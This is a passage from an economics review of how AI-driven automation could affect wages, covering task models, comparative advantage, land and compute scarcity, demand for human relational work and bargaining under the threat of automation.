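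If there are always harder tasks left for people, the outcome depends on how fast machines take them over compared with how fast capital accumulates. More capital makes the remaining human work more valuable, while automation crowds people into fewer tasks. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, capital eventually grows by 18% a year if automation is fast enough, which gives these results:

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run growth in wages |
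|---|---|
| 1% | 2% a year |
| 9% | 18% a year |
| 15% | 6% a year |
| 20% | None, after a fall to the return on capital |

Faster automation is good for wages until the automation rate reaches 9% a year. At that rate wages grow as fast as capital can, and above it capital can't grow fast enough to keep up with automation. When the automation rate is 15%, output grows by 18% a year and wages by 6%, so the labour share falls towards zero while wages rise forever. (Korinek and Suh write that the labour share approaches one in this case, which must be a slip, because output grows faster than wages.) *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) cites an earlier model by Ray and Mookherjee in which the labour share also approaches zero while wages rise forever.

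Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages roughly keep pace. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth simulation, a wave of automation leaves a long tail of tasks to people, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse early but start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make labour scarce again. Restrepo rules out such a recovery by assuming that machines can eventually do every task.

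These averages hide differences between workers. In a version where people differ in the hardest task they can do, workers earn only the return on capital once machines can do every task they can. A shrinking minority at the top can earn more and more.

The supply of capital also matters long before full automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the years to 2030 with AI doing only some cognitive work. As in the task model, the whole productivity gain would go to wages if capital were available at an unchanged return. When capital is scarce, its return rises, and each 1% increase in the return lowers the wage by about two thirds of a per cent. In the middle scenario, this reduces AI's boost to the average wage in 2030 from 5.5% to 1.9%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's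 cognitive work by 2030 and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Pay is then 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations than it would have been without AI, and 34% higher in other occupations. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and they leave out advances in robotics, which could threaten the gains in manual work.

If automation can advance faster than capital accumulates, a government could protect wages by slowing automation. In Korinek and Suh's 20-year scenario, a government that cared only about wage growth would leave automation alone until about year 14, then hold it back so that wages kept growing instead of collapsing. The lost output would be small at first but would eventually approach 100% of what the economy could have produced. By then, workers could be better off under full automation with even a modest share of the extra income, provided that the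 owners of capital were made to pay it.

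## Whether comparative advantage keeps wages above subsistence

Comparative advantage means that people could still gain from trade under full automation, but it doesn't guarantee that their pay would reach subsistence, meaning enough to buy food and other necessities. A person has a comparative advantage over a machine in a task if doing it means giving up less of other work than it would for the machine. Even a person who is worse than machines at every task has a comparative advantage in at least one, so a common reply to fears of full automation is that people would always have work. Whether that work would pay enough to live on depends on how scarce compute, land and energy are.

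### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose an AI system can draft 10 contracts or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can draft 1 contract or cook 5 meals. The AI system is faster at both. But in the time it takes to cook a meal, the AI system could draft a whole contract, while the person could draft only a fifth of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in cooking, and the AI system has one in drafting.

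Working alone for eight hours, the person could produce 4 contracts and 20 meals. If a meal trades for half a contract, the person can instead cook 40 meals, keep 20 and exchange the other 20 for 10 contracts. The machine's owner gains too, because drafting those 10 contracts takes the machine one hour and cooking the 20 meals would have taken it two.

Both sides gain at any price between a fifth of a contract and one contract per meal. If machines vastly outnumber people, the price is at the top of that range. People can't cook all the meals, so machines have to cook some, and each meal sells for the one contract a machine gives up to cook it. The person's 20 spare meals then buy 20 contracts. Restrepo uses the same trade theory to explain why AGI needn't leave whole fields of work to people: a large trading partner can produce everything and set the prices, while only the small one specialises.

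### The argument from scarce compute

The economics blogger Noah Smith applied this principle to AI. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. His argument has four steps:

1. The amount of compute is limited at any moment, so using it for one task means not using it for another.
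2. Human work needs no compute, so this limit doesn't apply to people.
3. As AI makes society richer, people will pay more for its best uses, so compute will always be too valuable to spend on everything.
4. It therefore makes sense to leave the less valuable tasks to people, and a very rich society can pay them well.

In Smith's example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor $200. But the compute that the AI doctor needs could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human doctor sees the patient. He adds that if output per head reached $10 million a year, rich people wouldn't hesitate to pay $2,000 for an appointment.

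The third step is the doubtful one, because the total value of compute can keep rising while the value of each unit falls. Suppose compute is so abundant that the amount needed for one AI appointment is worth only $100 in its best remaining use. Competition would then bring the price of an AI appointment down to $100. If one AI appointment does as much good as five human ones, the human doctor still has a comparative advantage and still has patients, but can't charge more than $20 per appointment.

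*Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* describes two standard principles that lead to opposite conclusions about the price of AGI. Extra workers have always found new and valuable things to do, which suggests that AGI would stay expensive however much of it there was. But manufacturers make more of any product that sells for well above its cost, which suggests that the price of AGI would fall steeply. The paper seems right to treat the two outcomes as equally plausible. If the price did fall steeply, people would be competing with a very cheap substitute.

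Smith replies that chips are hard to make for reasons that more energy wouldn't solve. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. But a doubling in factory cost doesn't make compute more expensive if the new factory produces more than twice as much of it. Thompson and colleagues reproduce figures showing that microprocessor performance per dollar kept improving, although the annual improvement shrank from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. The slowdown gives Smith some support. However, *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and scarce goods, finds that even a fixed stock of compute earns a lasting premium only if demand keeps pressing against its capacity. The first step of Smith's argument, that compute is finite, doesn't guarantee such demand.

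Smith also worries about the speed of change. AI might take over medicine and then leave it to people again ten years later, once compute had become more valuable elsewhere. By then many medical schools would have closed.

### Jobs that don't pay enough to live on

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, objects that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, however low, because anyone can find work by accepting low enough pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise points out that the principle doesn't determine how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will receive the gains.

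The usual example is horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but whose numbers collapsed once motor vehicles arrived. Horses needed stables on city land and people to look after them, and both had become more valuable in other uses. Feed wasn't the problem, since Smith notes that calories were getting cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer of them.

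A person can be in the same position. The cook in the first example could go back to working alone because the example ignored the cost of a kitchen and ingredients, but a tenant farmer has to pay for land. Suppose a plot yields 4 tonnes of grain a year, rent takes 2, and the farmer needs 1 to live on. The farmer keeps 2 tonnes and lives reasonably well. If a data centre operator offers the landlord the equivalent of 3.5 tonnes a year, the farmer has to match the offer to keep the plot and is left with half a tonne. The farmer is as productive as before but can no longer survive on the work. A farmer who owned the plot could lease it to the operator and live on the 3.5 tonnes without working.

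The no-AGI-zone proof that total wages can't fall below their old level also fails when land is scarce, because people in the zone would face rents like the farmer's. Thompson and colleagues note that the result would hold again only if AI could replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

Smith largely agrees. When he republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he wrote that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and he called for some limits on data centres. Markets have directed resources away from people who needed them before. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves households short, and historians think growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s. Smith and Barnett now disagree mostly about whether something other than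 land and energy will keep compute scarce.

### What happens when the workforce grows tenfold

Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the number of workers. He uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, in which each input earns a fixed share of income. With illustrative shares of 65% for labour and 35% for capital, output is

Y = L^0.65 × K^0.35

where L counts both people and the machines that can replace them, and K is other capital, such as factories and roads. If land earns 5% of income, taken from capital's share, output becomes L^0.65 × K^0.30 × W^0.05, where W is a fixed amount of land. The wage is the marginal product of L. The table shows what happens when machines make the effective workforce ten times larger and technology stays the same.

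| What grows tenfold | Output | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 4.5 times | 45% |
| Labour and capital | 10 times | 100% |
| Labour and capital, with land fixed | 8.9 times | 89% |

In the first row, the wage falls because each worker has a tenth as much capital to work with. Barnett thinks this could happen soon after AGI arrives, because the world's compute doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. But machines could also build factories and railways, and the wage would then recover, as in the second row. People would still do only a tenth of the work, so their share of income would be 6.5% instead of 65%.

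The first row also assumes that machines are perfect substitutes for people. If they were imperfect substitutes, the 1/α threshold from *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* would apply. This threshold is about 2.9 when ordinary capital earns 35% of income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* implies the same threshold, and finds that labour income can hold up even close to full automation if ordinary capital grows fast enough or AI makes the remaining human work much more productive. The threshold offers little protection against AGI as Barnett defines it, because such AGI can replace workers in every task.

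In the third row, the wage ends up 11% lower because the supply of land is fixed. A 12% improvement in technology would offset this. Each further tenfold expansion would lower the wage by another 11%, so halving it would take a millionfold expansion. If technology improved by just 1% a year, the wage would hold steady even if machines and capital grew tenfold every 12 years. If workers started at 20 times subsistence and technology didn't improve, it would take 26 tenfold expansions to bring them down to subsistence. If land and other fixed inputs earned 20% of income, it would take between six and seven. Barnett's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how important those inputs become. Their share of income could grow as they became scarcer, if machines couldn't easily replace them, but Cobb-Douglas assumes constant shares.

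Those figures measure the wage in goods of every kind, but survival depends mostly on food, which needs a lot of land. In the third row, land rent rises almost ninefold. If land makes up 30% of the cost of food, food becomes about 78% more expensive relative to other output, and an hour's pay buys only half as much food as before. After a thousandfold expansion, an hour's pay would buy an eighth as much. Wages could therefore fall below subsistence while the average real wage was still fairly high.

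Rents don't have to rise this much. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* finds that automation raises the price of a good in fixed supply only if people spend less on the automated goods. Suppose a household spends £500 a month on automated goods and their price halves. If it then buys 50% more of them, it spends £375 and has £125 more for housing. If it buys three times as much, it spends £750 and has £250 less for housing. In both cases, demand for the same land from data centres would still push rents up.

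Fixed inputs can also lower wages long before AGI. Korinek and Suh add one to their slowest scenario, in which wages would otherwise rise forever. If the fixed input earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce relative to capital. The fixed input reduces the return on additional capital until owners stop accumulating more. Automation continues, so it eventually outpaces capital accumulation, however many hard tasks are left for people. This version of the model includes no technological progress apart from automation.

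### The running cost of a machine

Before industrialisation, scarce land kept wages near subsistence. Wages couldn't stay below that level for long, because some people would starve and the survivors' labour would become scarcer and better paid. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor. Owners could keep adding machines as long as the machines earned more than they cost to run, so wages could fall to that running cost.

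Suppose energy eventually becomes the only cost, and a machine can do a person's job on 100 watts, roughly what a human body uses. The machine needs 0.8 kilowatt-hours for an eight-hour day, so a day of human work is worth the price of 0.8 kilowatt-hours. But the person needs about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food a day. Even if food cost no more than electricity per unit of energy, a day's pay would buy only a third of a day's food, and in practice food costs far more. A rise in energy prices wouldn't help, because the wage and the cost of food would rise together. The person could break even only if the machine needed at least 300 watts.

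Barnett expects that machines could eventually do more work than people with the same energy or less. People tire, forget things and lose concentration, and they didn't evolve to do modern jobs. But his wage floor applies only at the end of a long process. Until then, human wages would be higher because chips and robots have to be replaced as they wear out, and because their owners can charge more than the running cost while machines are scarce.

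### Barnett's forecast and the replies to it

In January 2025, Barnett guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett had already allowed for things that could keep wages up, including faster innovation, laws that protect workers, customers who prefer human service and distrust of AI in management and government. In October, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) again predicted in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, "potentially below subsistence level", but gave no new probabilities. Their employer, Mechanize, aims to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

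One reply is that AI would also speed up innovation. Barnett thinks this could keep wages up for many years, but not forever. He calculates that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good argument against endless growth, but it has little bearing on the next century, when growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by only 2.7. For wages to fall below subsistence by 2125, either AI would have to use up most of the possible improvements by then, or land and energy would have to become scarce faster than innovation could make up for it.

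Korinek and Suh also model automated research. In that version, technology improves faster and faster once machines do enough of the work, and wages eventually rise sharply along with output, even though the labour share falls. They expect fixed inputs to eventually limit this growth, but they don't model fixed inputs and automated research together. In a survey, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the kinds of technology people develop.

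AI might also make food and energy cheaper. Restrepo argues that AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and some data centres could go in deserts or at sea, where they wouldn't displace crops. Farming methods that need less land would help even more. If land made up 10% of the cost of food instead of 30%, the tenfold expansion would reduce the amount of food an hour's pay could buy by about 21% instead of half. Even with cheaper food, people would still need affordable housing, and horse numbers fell despite cheap feed.

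Governments could also reserve land and energy for people. Smith thinks most governments would limit AI's use of energy, or tax its owners, before they let people starve. Reserving farmland would keep food cheaper, but it wouldn't protect farmers' pay if a robot could work the same fields. A cap on data centres could keep food cheaper and protect pay, because it would leave more land and energy for people and keep compute scarce, which would make human work more valuable. But the economy would lose whatever the unbuilt data centres could have produced.

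Barnett's forecast is only about wages. He expects most people to live comfortably after AGI on investments, welfare payments and charity. He and his colleagues think even a small amount of capital will probably be enough for a comfortable retirement. Someone who owned nothing would depend on the government or on other people's generosity. Barnett doesn't rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or revolution, in which case they might be unable to earn enough to survive.

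## Work that customers want a person to do

Relational work is work that buyers value partly because a human does it. For example, people pay to hear singers in concert even though the recordings sound better at home. In forecasting that wages would fall, Barnett made some allowance for customers who prefer human service. If enough customers do, people could keep earning good wages even after machines can do everything else, because no amount of compute makes a machine human.

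### What counts as relational work

Work is relational if buyers would pay more for a person to do it even when they knew a machine would do it exactly as well. Plumbing probably isn't relational. Plumbers keep their work today because robots do it badly, but someone with a burst pipe just wants it fixed. Korinek also separates the wish for human contact from distrust of machines and from laws that require a human. Distrust may fade as machines prove reliable, and legislators can change a law, so neither shows that buyers value the human as such.

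Chess is the clearest example of work that customers want a person to do. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still follow human tournaments. Korinek argues that spectators of sport and the arts want to see a fellow human push human limits. But a few hundred players can entertain a worldwide audience, so chess supports very few jobs.

Some customers want a person to tailor their clothes, though most people buying a work shirt aren't paying for that. In his April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, points out that Armani makes its ready-to-wear lines with industrial machines but keeps a lot of human work in its most expensive suits. He thinks machines could match those suits in looks and function, and that buyers are partly paying for the human involvement.

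The barista is his main example. Coffee is easy to mechanise, and Starbucks spent years automating its shops and trimming staff. It then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats with persuading customers to stay longer. This is weak evidence that customers want a person to make their coffee, because the seats and cups changed too, and the extra staff may have helped by shortening the queues.

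Patients want a person for only some of a nurse's work. Few mind if a machine measures their blood pressure, but many would mind being alone with one when they were frightened. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* (2026), Imas says a doctor's job would still be relational if patients would pay extra for a person to deliver the diagnosis and support them, even if AI did everything else. Far fewer nurses or doctors might be needed for that part alone than are employed today.

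Judges are the hardest case to classify. The people in court don't choose the judge or pay for the service, and the law requires a human, so the job could survive without being relational. It would be relational if people wanted a human to judge them even when a machine's rulings were fairer. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, told Patel that he expects reliance on human judges and jurors to be temporary, because ideas about who should hold such roles have changed many times.

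Customers sometimes prefer not to deal with a person. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Human or Robot?*, studied 241,517 parcels delivered on Chinese university campuses, where customers could choose a courier or a robot. Robots carried 57% of them. Customers were about 11% more likely to choose a robot for embarrassing products such as condoms and lingerie, and slightly more likely to choose a courier in bad weather. Price also affected the choice, so the 57% doesn't show what people would choose at equal prices. Embarrassment must also count against human workers in some medical and personal services.

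### Why richer people might buy more of it

About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and under 2% do today. Machines made food cheap, but people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things and workers moved into producing those. Imas expects AI to have a similar effect on everything machines can make. Cheaper goods raise real incomes, and richer people spend a larger share of their income on things like restaurant meals, live entertainment and education, where he thinks a person's involvement is part of what they are buying.

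Spending can shift because of price effects or income effects. A price effect occurs when a product gets cheaper and people don't buy enough extra to keep spending as much on it. An income effect occurs when people get richer and want different things, even if relative prices don't change. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimate that income effects explain over 75% of past shifts between agriculture, manufacturing and services. If that pattern continues, richer customers could shift their spending towards relational work even if its relative price stayed the same. However, the estimate covers all services, including banking and parcel delivery, and doesn't show how much of the shift was towards services that people want from a human.

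The outcome depends heavily on how quickly such spending grows with income. Suppose a household spends £4,000 of its £40,000 income on relational services, and its income then grows tenfold. If each 1% rise in income raises this spending by 1.2%, the spending reaches about £63,000, and its share of income rises from 10% to 16%. If each 1% rise adds only 0.8%, the spending reaches about £25,000, and its share falls to 6%, although the household still buys far more human service than before.

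Imas also expects help from Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services to become relatively expensive when their productivity grows more slowly than the rest of the economy's. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did 200 years ago, but their pay has had to keep up with what they could earn in other jobs. Imas considers the resulting rise in ticket prices a benefit when it keeps people employed, though it is usually considered a problem. But if machines did all the other jobs, no factory or office would compete for musicians, and their pay would depend on how much customers spent and how many people wanted to be musicians. If spending on relational work tripled while five times as many people looked for such work, average pay would fall by 40%.

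Imas cites current household spending as evidence that the rich want more human service. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. The economist Joachim Hubmer has found that richer households spend relatively more on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

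Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people at one moment misses the new products that come with growth. In a comment on the essay, he notes that since the Dark Ages the rich have probably spent a larger share of their money on human performers than the poor have. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet the share of spending that goes to performers is still close to zero. He asked Patel's listeners to imagine a Mongolian centuries ago trying to predict what people would buy once machines had made them rich. Knowing only horses, yurts and yogurt, the Mongolian might have concluded that people would soon have enough of all three and spend the rest on singers. But people invented other things to buy. Trammell expects AI to speed up such inventions, and his central prediction is that inherently human services will remain a negligible share of spending.

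Singers may be a misleading example, because one singer can serve millions of listeners through recordings, while one nurse can't comfort millions of patients. Imas replies that the relational sector is much broader than performance, with nearly 50 million Americans employed in education, care, hospitality and similar services. But many of those people have jobs because machines can't yet clean a hotel room or lift a patient, so the figure is weak evidence of how many customers would insist on a person if machines could do the work.

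A huge number of machines wouldn't by itself prove Trammell right. Patel says he found it hard to imagine trillions of robots earning less than a few billion people, until he remembered computer chips. The number of transistors has grown at least a trillionfold, but Patel says work by the economist Chad Jones shows that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. The outcome depends on whether people keep finding valuable new uses for machines.

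Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, but he argues that spending and jobs in rich countries will shift towards relational work and that this will keep the share from falling to zero. He is more worried about poorer countries that make standard goods for export, because they could lose their foreign customers before they are rich enough to buy much human service from one another.

### Exclusivity and human-made labels

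Imas thinks demand for relational work is hard to satisfy because people want things that others want and can't have. *Mimetic Dominance and the Economics of Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2020) tested this by auctioning custom T-shirts. In some groups, the experimenters barred randomly chosen people from bidding. When four bidders knew that two others had been barred, their average bid was almost twice that of four bidders in a group with nobody excluded. It was also nearly 60% higher than the average bid in groups of six bidders, who faced more competition.

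Every auction had only one shirt, so exclusion didn't raise bids by making the shirt seem rarer. In another version, the experimenters barred the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and bids hardly rose. In a second experiment, participants stated the most they would pay for a shirt without having to outbid anyone, and random exclusion raised this amount by nearly 50%. A later version of the work, *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2024), reports that willingness to pay rises as more people are excluded.

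These results don't favour human work on their own, because a machine could also be limited to making one T-shirt. The evidence linking exclusivity to human work comes from an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy instead of one of many added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist, but only 21% to the value of one made by AI. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes an object feel reproducible however few copies exist. (He made a stronger claim to Patel, that it made no difference whether there was one copy of the AI print or 500.) Exclusivity may well help tailors and painters, but it is less relevant to nurses, because patients don't benefit when other people go without one.

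Other studies have tested whether a label is enough to make people value human work more. In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people judged art labelled as human-made to be more valuable than art labelled as AI-made. But according to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, they did not value the human work any more highly when they saw it without any reference to AI. ECU's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes another study in which consumers valued human art more. In research described by MIT Sloan, Yunhao Zhang and a colleague found that people who knew the source favoured human content but were not averse to AI content.

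People may also say they prefer human work without paying more for it. In an experiment that researchers described in Stuff (2025), over 650 Americans read a short story that ChatGPT had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Participants said they preferred stories by humans, but most spent the same amount of time and money whether or not the story was labeled as AI-written.

### A market for computer games

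Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market in which people competed with AI for customers' money. They recruited 1,025 Americans for three studies:

- In the first, 296 people designed computer games and then bought games from one another.
- In the second, 180 professionals designed games. They were game developers, graphic designers and content creators.
- In the third, 549 people only bought games, choosing from those that amateurs, professionals and AI had designed.

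Each designer began with a plain black-and-white game, such as a version of Pong, and sent three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent, trying out the game between rounds. For the competing games, another AI model received the plain game and a standard request to make it more creative, engaging and fun. It wrote one paragraph of ideas for the same coding agent, but couldn't test the result or ask for changes.

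Customers stated the most they would pay, up to a dollar, to play the new game instead of the plain one for at least a minute. Because a randomly drawn price then determined whether they bought it, they had no reason to understate the amount. Human designers in the first study earned whatever their customer was willing to pay.

Customers in that study were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the human ones, a gap of 0.31 standard deviations. In the third study, customers valued the professionals' games 0.16 standard deviations less than the AI's. Customers also rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. Among the games by hundreds of human designers, Conlon and Schwardmann found no outstanding group that beat the AI's best. They suggest that customers preferred the AI's games partly because the AI had more ideas. Its single message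 to the coding agent averaged 235 words, while professionals wrote 89 words per game over all three rounds and amateurs wrote 60.

The designers hadn't expected this. Amateurs predicted that customers would pay 9 cents more for their own game than for the AI's, and professionals predicted 17 cents more. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the AI's idea, before playing its game.

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether customers cared about human authorship by telling some of them who had designed each game. Customers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games if they weren't told and 6.0 cents more if they were. The uninformed customers couldn't identify the human-designed games, putting the chance of a human designer at 59% for the AI's games and 58% for the human ones. Telling customers that their money would go to the human designer also made no difference.

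The drop from 6.8 to 6.0 cents is far too small to distinguish from chance. The reported significance test implies a margin of error of about 6 cents, so the human premium could have been almost large enough to cancel the AI's advantage, though a premium of 10 cents or more is very unlikely. The coding agent also wrote all the code for the human games, so they were partly AI products. If AI involvement spoils the appeal of human work, as the art-print experiment suggests, customers may have seen little difference between a game that a person directed and one that AI designed alone. Much creative work is now done by people directing AI, so the result may apply widely, but it doesn't show what people would pay for a game that a human wrote from scratch.

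Customers also ignored what the work was worth to the designers when making their choices. About 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their game, and 92% would have paid something to do the design task rather than skip it. Designers who watched the AI work later made better games but were slightly less proud of them.

### Care, teaching and very good machines

The buyers of these games never met the designers and typically played for about a minute. A pupil may spend a year with the same teacher, and a patient may want the nurse in the room. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their findings to apply to the kind of creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, though they can't rule out that customers would care more if they knew the person who made the product. Their experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt that a "made by humans" label will protect illustrators or game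 designers, but it is much weaker evidence about carers and teachers.

Surveys suggest that people are more reluctant to hand emotional matters to AI than other matters. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents rated how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do it completely, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

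| Area | Average answer | Wanted AI to do none of it | Wanted AI to do all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10% | 21% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | not stated | 10% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 32% | 10% |

Even for emotional support, about two thirds wanted AI to do at least some of the work. Much of the reluctance may also come from doubts about how good AI is. Across all the tasks, a one-point increase in trust in AI, on a five-point scale, went with a 0.47-point increase in the amount people wanted to delegate. A one-point increase in worry that automation would make life less fulfilling went with a decrease of only 0.08 points. If trust drives the answers, people will delegate more as AI improves. Someone who doesn't want AI to write a poem may also want to write it themselves rather than pay a poet.

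Restrepo doubts that people would still prefer a human if a machine were much better. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or deny a sick child better medical care because it lacked the human touch. In his model, the human touch means that a machine needs extra compute to make up for not being human. That would cap the wage for such work, though perhaps at a high level.

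His argument is convincing where the customer mainly wants a result, such as a child's recovery. It doesn't work for chess, because a stronger machine still isn't a human champion. Teaching and therapy are in between. Suppose a family would pay £20 an hour extra for a human tutor over a machine that teaches equally well. If the machine improves until its lessons are worth £30 an hour more than the tutor's, the family switches to the machine. If the family then becomes richer and would pay £50 extra for a human, it switches back. Korinek thinks demand for people in these services may decline as machines improve and customers give up more quality by choosing a person. Imas's argument implies that rising incomes would increase demand, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

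Imas told Patel that the data needed to find out don't exist. He wants researchers to measure how much people would pay for a service if a human did a particular task, and how much if a machine did it. The short-story experiment suggests they should use real purchases, since people may claim a preference they won't pay for. Tastes could also change as people get used to AI. Imas suggests that evolution would favour people who prefer human company, because they are more likely to find a mate. Even if he is right, evolution is too slow to protect jobs this century.

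### Who would pay for it

Relational work could support a decent living even if it were a small part of the economy, because average pay can rise while the labour share falls. If total income grows from 100 to 1,000 and the labour share falls from 60% to 15%, labour income rises from 60 to 150.

The average could hide large differences between workers. Julia Willemyns, in *At least you're likable*, expects relational work to split into many small fields, each with its own stars. The best reviewer of fountain pens might take most of the audience and leave little for the tenth-best. She also points out that social skills are about as heritable as IQ, so the winners wouldn't have earned their advantage any more than today's do. Steep hierarchies seem most likely where one person can reach a large audience online. A carer can look after only a few people at a time, so care should have more room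 for ordinary workers.

It also matters who the customers are. In the example, owners receive 850 of the 1,000. Suppose that all remaining paid work is relational, that workers own no capital, and that they spend 10% of their wages on one another's services and the rest on machine-made goods. Labour income then depends on how much the owners spend on human services:

| Share of owners' income spent on relational work | Labour income | Change from 60 |
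|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | −46% |
| 6% | 63 | +4% |
| 10% | 100 | +67% |
| 16% | 151 | +152% |

In the first row, the economy has grown tenfold and pay has fallen by almost half. Patel describes the underlying problem as a leak. People spend part of their income on machine-made goods, and that money returns to workers only if the machines' owners spend it on human services, such as coffee made by a barista.

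Very rich people don't spend most of their wealth on services. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares. Reinvested money still supports jobs today, because people are needed to build things like data centres. If robots could do all the building, owners would employ people only through what they consumed. Their time also limits how many people they can employ. Someone who is awake for 112 hours a week and is served by one person at a time can keep fewer than three full-time workers busy, although they could employ more by hiring teams or buying handmade things that take up little of their time.

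Imas replies that owners would invest less and consume more once extra machines were worth less to them. Trammell explained to Patel how that could happen even with very fast growth. One robot might become 100 robots in a year, but the number of ballerinas would stay the same, so each robot would buy far fewer ballet performances. An owner who wanted to see ballet would gain little by waiting.

Demand for human work can sustain the labour share only if owners of capital eventually want something other than more machines. Trammell warns that those who don't will save the most and could eventually own nearly everything, which would push the labour share towards zero. In the past, large fortunes shrank because heirs squandered them or foundations gave them away. Patel thinks longer lives, or trusts designed to keep accumulating, could prevent that. Imas said he had no answer to the possibility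 that a few such owners would be enough to drive the labour share down. If AI capital were widely owned, demand for human work would no longer depend on the tastes of a few people, and workers would have another income if that demand were weak.

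## How replaceability changes wage bargaining

The option to automate a job can lower the worker's pay even if the employer never uses it. If an employer could automate the job for £30 an hour, the person who holds it will struggle to get more than £30, however much they add to the firm's income. The models of full automation mostly leave this effect out because they assume competitive markets, in which workers and employers have nothing to bargain over. In practice, there often is something to bargain over.

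### The bargaining formula

If a worker and an employer fail to agree, each falls back on an outside option. The worker might take another job or live on benefits, while the employer might hire someone else, use a machine or leave the work undone. Economists often describe the resulting wage with this formula:

wage = worker's outside option + bargaining share × (worker's value to the employer − worker's outside option)

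The worker's value to the employer is the most the employer would pay to keep that worker. The difference in brackets is the surplus, and the bargaining share is the part of it that goes to the worker.

Suppose a worker adds £50 an hour, could earn £20 elsewhere and gets half the surplus. The wage is 20 + ½ × (50 − 20) = £35. Then a machine becomes available that can do the job equally well for £30 an hour. The employer would no longer pay more than £30 to keep the worker, so the wage falls to 20 + ½ × (30 − 20) = £25, even though the worker keeps the job. If other employers automate too, the amount the worker could earn elsewhere may also fall.

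| Situation | Value to the employer | Outside option | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | £50 | £20 | £35 |
| A machine can do the job for £30 | £30 | £20 | £25 |
| Other employers automate too | £30 | £16 | £23 |
| The machine's cost falls to £15 | £15 | £16 | None: the job goes |

In the last row, the employer won't pay more than £15 and the worker won't accept less than £16, so no wage suits both.

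With the machine available, higher productivity also no longer raises pay by itself. If the worker and the machine both improve to produce £60 an hour, the employer still won't pay more than £30 for the work, so the wage in the second row stays at £25. The worker gains only by improving in a way the machine can't match. If the worker alone produces £10 more an hour, the wage rises to £30.

A worker rent is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. It is £15 in the first row and £5 in the second. Extra pay for dangerous work isn't a rent, because it compensates for the danger. High pay for a scarce skill isn't a rent either if other employers would also pay highly for it. The employer in the first row also has some monopsony power, since it pays £35 for £50 of output and the worker has no better offer. A worker can therefore earn a rent and still be paid less than the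 value of their output.

### How the threat of automation lowers pay

Leduc and Liu (2024), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, build this threat into a model of the American business cycle. An earlier version, *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2020), sets out how it works:

1. A firm with an unfilled position finds out what it would cost to automate it.
2. If the cost is low enough, the firm installs a robot and withdraws the vacancy. Otherwise it looks for a worker.
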